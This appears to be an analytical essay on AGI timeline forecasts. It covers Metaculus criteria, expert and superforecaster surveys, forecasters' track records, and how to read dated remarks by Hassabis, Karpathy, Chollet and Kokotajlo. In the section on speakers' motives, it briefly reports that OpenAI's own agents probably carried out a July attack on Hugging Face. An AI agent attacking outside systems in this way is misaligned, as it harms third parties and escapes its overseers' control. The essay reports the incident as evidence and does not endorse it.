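Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a community median. Its two main AGI questions have about 1,700 and 1,900 forecasters. Both questions depend on lists of tests written in 2020.

The easier question concerns "weakly general AI". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists its four tests:

- The system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people.
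- It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge.
- It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, working from images of the pages.
- It must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus requires one integrated system to do all of this, so a developer can't join four specialised programs together.

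The harder question requires an AI system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, answer questions in many academic subjects and solve programming problems on the first attempt. *When will the first general AI system*, a prediction-market copy of the question, can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

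| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

In 2020, forecasters expected general AI in about 50 years. By February 2025, their median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, but that date then slipped by about three years. The range of the forecast was still wide in June 2026, when its middle half ran from March 2029 to June 2041.

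In the year to July 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved about 16 months later, so the expected wait grew even as models improved rapidly. The list of tests is a more likely explanation than a loss of confidence in AI. Companies have little financial reason to fool judges in a defunct test format or finish a 1984 video game under the question's exact conditions. Forecasters therefore have to estimate when a developer will choose to meet the criteria, as well as when a system could. Similarly, the harder question might remain open for years after AI could do most office work, if robots still struggled with the model car.

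### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

AI Impacts sent its December 2024 survey to nearly 20,000 email addresses and got replies from about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents. A low response rate matters most if people with strong views about AI are more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is reassuring, but the people who answered may still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

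According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in its survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled. This is a serious gap, because these researchers can use unreleased models and see how much of their own work AI does. But they often own shares in their employers, so they stand to gain if investors believe AGI is near. Academics usually have less money at stake, though a professor who works on an alternative to language models has a professional reason to doubt scaling.

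Knowing how a model works is also different from knowing how to forecast. Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have no public forecasting record. Superforecasters do, but mainly on subjects such as elections and wars, where last year is usually a good guide to next year. The habit of expecting next year to resemble last year could mislead them when a trend is exponential.

### Always the same distance away

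In the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and December 2024, and the forecast wait fell from 45 years to 18. This contradicts the critics' old joke that AGI is always 20 years away, because a fixed wait would push the date later in each new survey.

Metaculus forecasts fit the joke better, at least recently. The median forecast for general AI was just over five years away in February 2025 and just over six years away in July 2026. But in December 2024 the median was January 2032, so the wait has shortened by almost a year since then.

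Neither record shows that the dates are right. Researchers may move their forecasts earlier because of good evidence or because people around them are excited, and a survey can't show which.

### How well short-term forecasts have done

Nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The next best evidence of forecasters' accuracy comes from their predictions about AI test results, revenue and particular achievements, all of which most forecasters have underestimated.

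In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the results came out. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and it had found the same for three older benchmarks. The percentages can make this miss look larger than it was, because the set has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three.

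In a spring survey, panellists predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answers of experts, superforecasters and the public ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert also expected this to reach eight hours by 2030. That is 1.4 doublings from Mythos's level, which would take about six months at the recent rate, so the forecast implied a sharp slowdown.

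The largest error was in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. He writes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 seems to have solved one, less than two years after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

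Revenue grew faster than expected too. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's guess for the revenue of the industry's leading companies was too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

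Todd ranks AI experts above superforecasters and the public, and finds company leaders only slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. If the rule held for longer forecasts, Amodei's January 2026 forecast of one to two years would become a range from January 2027 to January 2032. There is little reason to trust the rule that far, since a promised product is much easier to foresee than an AI that excels across many sciences. Todd also argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in concluding that others' forecasts were too slow. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute came to a similar conclusion about its own experts.

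These errors aren't independent, which is one problem with correcting for them by moving every AGI date earlier. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Many forecasters assumed that it wouldn't, so they missed on several questions for the same reason.

People who predict benchmarks equally well can disagree completely about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups forecast 2025 about equally well, and the slight advantage of those who expected it later wasn't statistically significant. Someone like Erdil can correctly predict next year's scores and still expect that remote work won't be automated until 2045, because he thinks the tests leave out most of what such work requires.

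The record is the strongest evidence against late dates for AGI that depend on slow progress in tests or mathematics. Experts' revisions to their forecasts look small by comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among expert panellists who answered both times, the average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose only 0.2 on a ten-level scale in the nine months to May 2026. Superforecasters, who started lower, raised theirs by 0.39.

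## How to tell which position a statement takes

Survey organisers publish their questions with the answers, but readers often see an interview remark without the question that prompted it, and sometimes without its date. Six questions help readers judge how much of a forecast such a remark contains.

| Question | Example of an answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which definition of AGI? | Every cognitive ability that people have | A system that did most office work but never had an original idea wouldn't fulfil the forecast |
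| By what route? | Language models plus continual learning | The speaker rejects LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, whatever the date |
| What date, with what probability? | 50% by 2030 | No AGI by 2031 would be only mild evidence against the forecaster |
| Said when? | "Five years away", in January 2025 | The date is early 2030, even if someone repeats the remark in December 2026 |
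| On what conditions? | Investment keeps growing and nobody calls a halt | A treaty that stopped large training runs would leave the forecast untested |
| On what evidence? | The trend in task length | The speaker should change the date if that trend slows |

A reader first needs to know how the speaker defines AGI, because without a definition they can't compare the speaker's date with anyone else's. The position then depends on how and when the speaker expects AGI to arrive. A speaker who thinks present methods are enough holds the imminent position if the date is about 2029 or sooner, and the scaling position if it is between 2031 and 2036. A speaker who rules out language models as a route to AGI holds the new-architecture position, whatever the date.

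Many speakers answer only one or two of these questions, and it's safer to leave the gaps than to fill them from the speaker's reputation. Business Standard reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that AI helping to build its successors was driving the recent leap in the company's models. This remark supports the mechanism behind the imminent position, but it gives no date for AGI, so it doesn't commit him to that position.

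A forecast can also lose its date and its hedges when it is quoted. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* on John D. Cook's blog collects undated remarks by AI leaders, including Amodei's that the rate of improvement "does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". He said this on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, about a straight-line extrapolation that he didn't fully believe. TIME gives his view in 2025 as AGI "as early as 2026". A fuller quotation in amrithk's *AGI Timelines Are All Over the Map* includes his caveat that it could also take much longer. "As early as" gives only the earliest date in a range, so he would not be proved wrong if 2026 ended without AGI.

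### Hassabis: a near date and an unfinished route

News reports usually give only Demis Hassabis's newest estimate. The table converts six of his statements into calendar dates.

| Said in | Estimate | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| June 2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance in the next five to ten years | Even odds by some point between 2030 and 2035 |
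| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| April 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In October Hassabis said he was "updating nearer and nearer", and his estimates did move nearer in 2026. But they had moved later during 2025, so the newest one covers nearly the same years as the one he gave to Kantrowitz (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. Only his June 2025 statement, in Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, includes a percentage. Without one, a reader can't tell whether he is confident in "five to ten years" or thinks it has an even chance of being right.

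The May estimate shows why it helps to find the original. McDowell (2026) published an automated transcript of Hassabis's Stanford talk that gives the date as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", while Marcus quotes the same passage with the correct "2030". Someone relying on the transcript could have reported a forecast of 20 to 30 years.

In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), Hassabis guessed that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo, in addition to scaling. In April 2026 he still counted continual learning and better memory among the gaps and said that scaling was bringing somewhat smaller gains than it had at first, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. By May he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, according to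 Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), but he saw only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive. His October date fits the imminent position, but he expects AGI to need abilities that nobody has yet added to today's foundation models.

Hassabis's definition of AGI is also demanding. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his Einstein Test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system that automated most office work in 2028 might still fail this test.

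Hassabis rarely states the conditions behind his AGI dates. In the Stanford talk, he said he would have preferred to build AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which might have taken ten years longer. He therefore seems to assume in his dates that the race between companies will continue.

Many reports also get his job wrong. Tom's Guide called him "Google's AI chief" in October 2026, two months after he handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu. He advises on Google's models but no longer manages the people who build them. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and that he still leads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

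### Karpathy's decade

People quote Andrej Karpathy's remark that AGI is a decade away both as a sceptical view and as a sign that even sceptics expect AGI fairly soon. He made the remark to Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, so a decade means about 2035. He was objecting to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents, and he thought it would take about a decade before an agent could work like an employee or intern.

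Karpathy used OpenAI's early definition, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. In a post on X soon after the interview, he described the goal as something you would rather hire than a person for an arbitrary job. He thought the remaining work included research, but also connecting AI to the physical world, making it secure, and fitting it into society. His ten-year estimate therefore includes some of the delays that economic sceptics expect after AGI first exists.

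He told Patel that in ten years developers would probably still be training giant neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights in much the same way, with every part improved. That view is close to the late end of the scaling position, with continual learning added, and far from LeCun's. He gave no probability and relied mainly on intuition from about 15 years in the field. He also called ten years a "very bullish" timeline that seemed slow only compared with the hype.

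In early 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents had crossed a threshold of coherence around December 2025. He gave his ten-year estimate before that change, which is worth mentioning when quoting it now.

### Chollet's lost years

François Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by probably five to ten years. His reasons were that the leading companies had stopped publishing their research and that language models had drawn money and attention away from other ideas. He was comparing the real world with one in which OpenAI had behaved differently, so his remark gives no arrival date and nobody can test it directly.

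In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (October 2026), Afifi-Sabet repeated the remark without giving its year and added that no language model had come close to the mark on Chollet's benchmark. That claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 the month before. A reader could easily have thought that Chollet was responding to the models of 2026 and still expected AGI to be far off.

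His view had changed long before. In August 2025 he told Patel that his estimate had fallen from about ten years to about five, which points to 2030. Like Hassabis, he gives a fairly near date but still doesn't think that scaling language models will be enough. He left Google in 2024 and co-founded Ndea, a company that combines deep learning with program synthesis, an automated search for short programs that solve a problem.

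### How 2034 became a date for AGI

In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (12 October 2026), Voss writes that in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Later in the article, Voss gives 2034 for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. Superintelligence normally comes after AGI, so the two versions can't both be right.

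The figure comes from the model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025. *The Guardian* reported on 6 January 2026 that the new forecast set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence, which matches the body of Voss's article but contradicts its headline. Later that month, the AI Futures Project published a clarification saying that several news reports about its timelines contained substantial errors.

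Kokotajlo's personal estimate was earlier than the date Voss gives. Voss quotes him as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*, but in the same November 2025 post on X, Kokotajlo gave his current estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Voss also compares against 2027, although a footnote in the scenario put Kokotajlo's median somewhat later. His estimate moved from about 2028 to about 2030, a change of about two years rather than the seven Voss reported.

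The October article was also out of date. It described a well-known forecaster as becoming more cautious, but his group had been moving its dates earlier since April 2026. A month after the article appeared, the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

A reader could have caught the first mistake by asking which milestone the date referred to, and the last by asking when Kokotajlo made the statement. Neither check depends on how well he forecasts.

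### Four meanings of "AGI hype"

People who call something "AGI hype" may mean that the predicted date is too early, that the technical approach is wrong, that companies oversell their present systems, or that the person making the claim profits from it. Any of these charges can be true without the others, and each depends on different evidence.

Hassabis has said that current AI is overhyped, but he rejects the same criticism of short AGI timelines. In April 2026 he called AI "a bit overhyped" for that year and the next, but said people still greatly underestimated what it would do over about ten years. In the same interview he said AGI had a very good chance of arriving within five years.

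Whether a date for AGI is too early depends on the growth of compute, trends in ability, and the accuracy of earlier forecasts. Tim Dettmers, who works on the efficiency of AI hardware, made the claim that dates are too early testable in December 2025 by predicting that progress would stall by 2027. Voss reports Dettmers's figures for two successive Nvidia chip upgrades. The first tripled performance for 1.7 times the power, and the second raised it 2.5-fold for another 1.7 times the power and twice the chip area. Performance per watt rose by 76% and then by 47%. The gain shrank, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the three years before, so the stall would have to begin very soon for the prediction to come true.

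The claim that scaling language models is the wrong route to AGI depends on which abilities the models lack and whether ordinary additions can supply them. An agent that joined a company, learned the work over six months and improved as a good employee does would be much better evidence on this question than another mathematical proof by a model.

The charge that companies oversell their present systems has the best support, including Naam's comparison of public tests with real tasks inside AI companies. Jensen Huang's statement that "AGI has arrived" is the clearest example. But a system can be much worse than advertised and still be improving quickly, so this charge affects the date of AGI only if the gap between tests and real work doesn't close.

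Voss quotes Marcus as calling claims of imminent AGI "marketing" by people who don't know the original definitions or are deliberately setting a lower standard. The charge about definitions is more useful than the one about motive, because anyone can check which definition a speaker used. Even if Marcus is right about both, he needs separate evidence to show when AI will meet the stricter standard.

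### Why a motive doesn't settle a forecast

In 2025 amrithk sorted forecasters partly by their incentives and argued that Altman's early dates for AGI coincided with funding rounds and recruitment. But amrithk conceded that a business motive doesn't make a prediction wrong, because the companies with the most at stake often have the best information.

Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and then a company leader announces that it is coming. If the leader was 90% likely to say so whether or not it was true, the announcement isn't evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 30%. If the leader was 90% likely to say so if it was true and 60% likely if it wasn't, the reader should move up to 39%. A strong motive to make the announcement can make it useless as evidence, but it gives the reader no reason to go below 30%.

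It's also hard to find anyone without a motive. amrithk lists John Carmack among the people who don't need to impress investors, although Carmack founded an AI company. LeCun founded a company whose appeal depends on language models falling short. In January 2026 Hassabis objected to using AGI as a marketing term and said that current systems were "nowhere near" it. This was surprisingly modest, since his company sells Gemini, but he was also rejecting his competitor Altman's suggestion that the industry had already passed AGI.

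A speaker's motives matter most when outsiders have to take the speaker's word. Outsiders have checked the Riemann proof, so Anthropic's plans to sell shares have no bearing on whether it is correct. Those plans are a much better reason for caution about the redacted evidence on how much AI has sped up the company's research.

Afifi-Sabet reports a suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed alarming security incidents to advertise their models before selling shares. The companies may well benefit from such stories, but in the best-known case the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour independently. The incident is therefore good evidence of what those agents could do.

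### What each position predicts by the end of 2028

Two years of results could severely test the imminent position, but they couldn't refute the scaling position, under which AGI could arrive as late as about 2036, or show that a new architecture can't work. More mathematical proofs and higher scores on programming tests would hardly help decide among the three positions, because supporters of all three now expect them.

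The predictions below follow from the arguments for each position and assume no long, deliberate halt.

| Position | What it predicts by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent | AI chooses and runs most of the research at one or more leading companies. Progress keeps speeding up by more than the growth in compute can explain. Agents learn new jobs well enough that AGI has arrived or looks very close. | AI does far more of the research, but progress gets no faster. People still choose most of the important experiments. Agents still lose most of what they learn in ordinary jobs. |
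| Scaling | Larger training runs keep reducing the loss. Agents complete month-long software tasks about half the time. They also become more reliable at work that software can't check, though AGI may still be years away. | A much larger training run brings little improvement. Task length stops growing for a year or more. Gains stay confined to mathematics, programming and similar work. Companies cut spending while important abilities are still missing. |
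| New-architecture | Language models improve at checkable work but still can't learn an ordinary job over several months as a person does. They remain unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Alternatives may still be at the research stage. | A language model with modest additions learns a wide range of jobs about as well as people do. A system of this kind passes Legg's test for minimal AGI, including the months-long search for ordinary tasks it can't do. |
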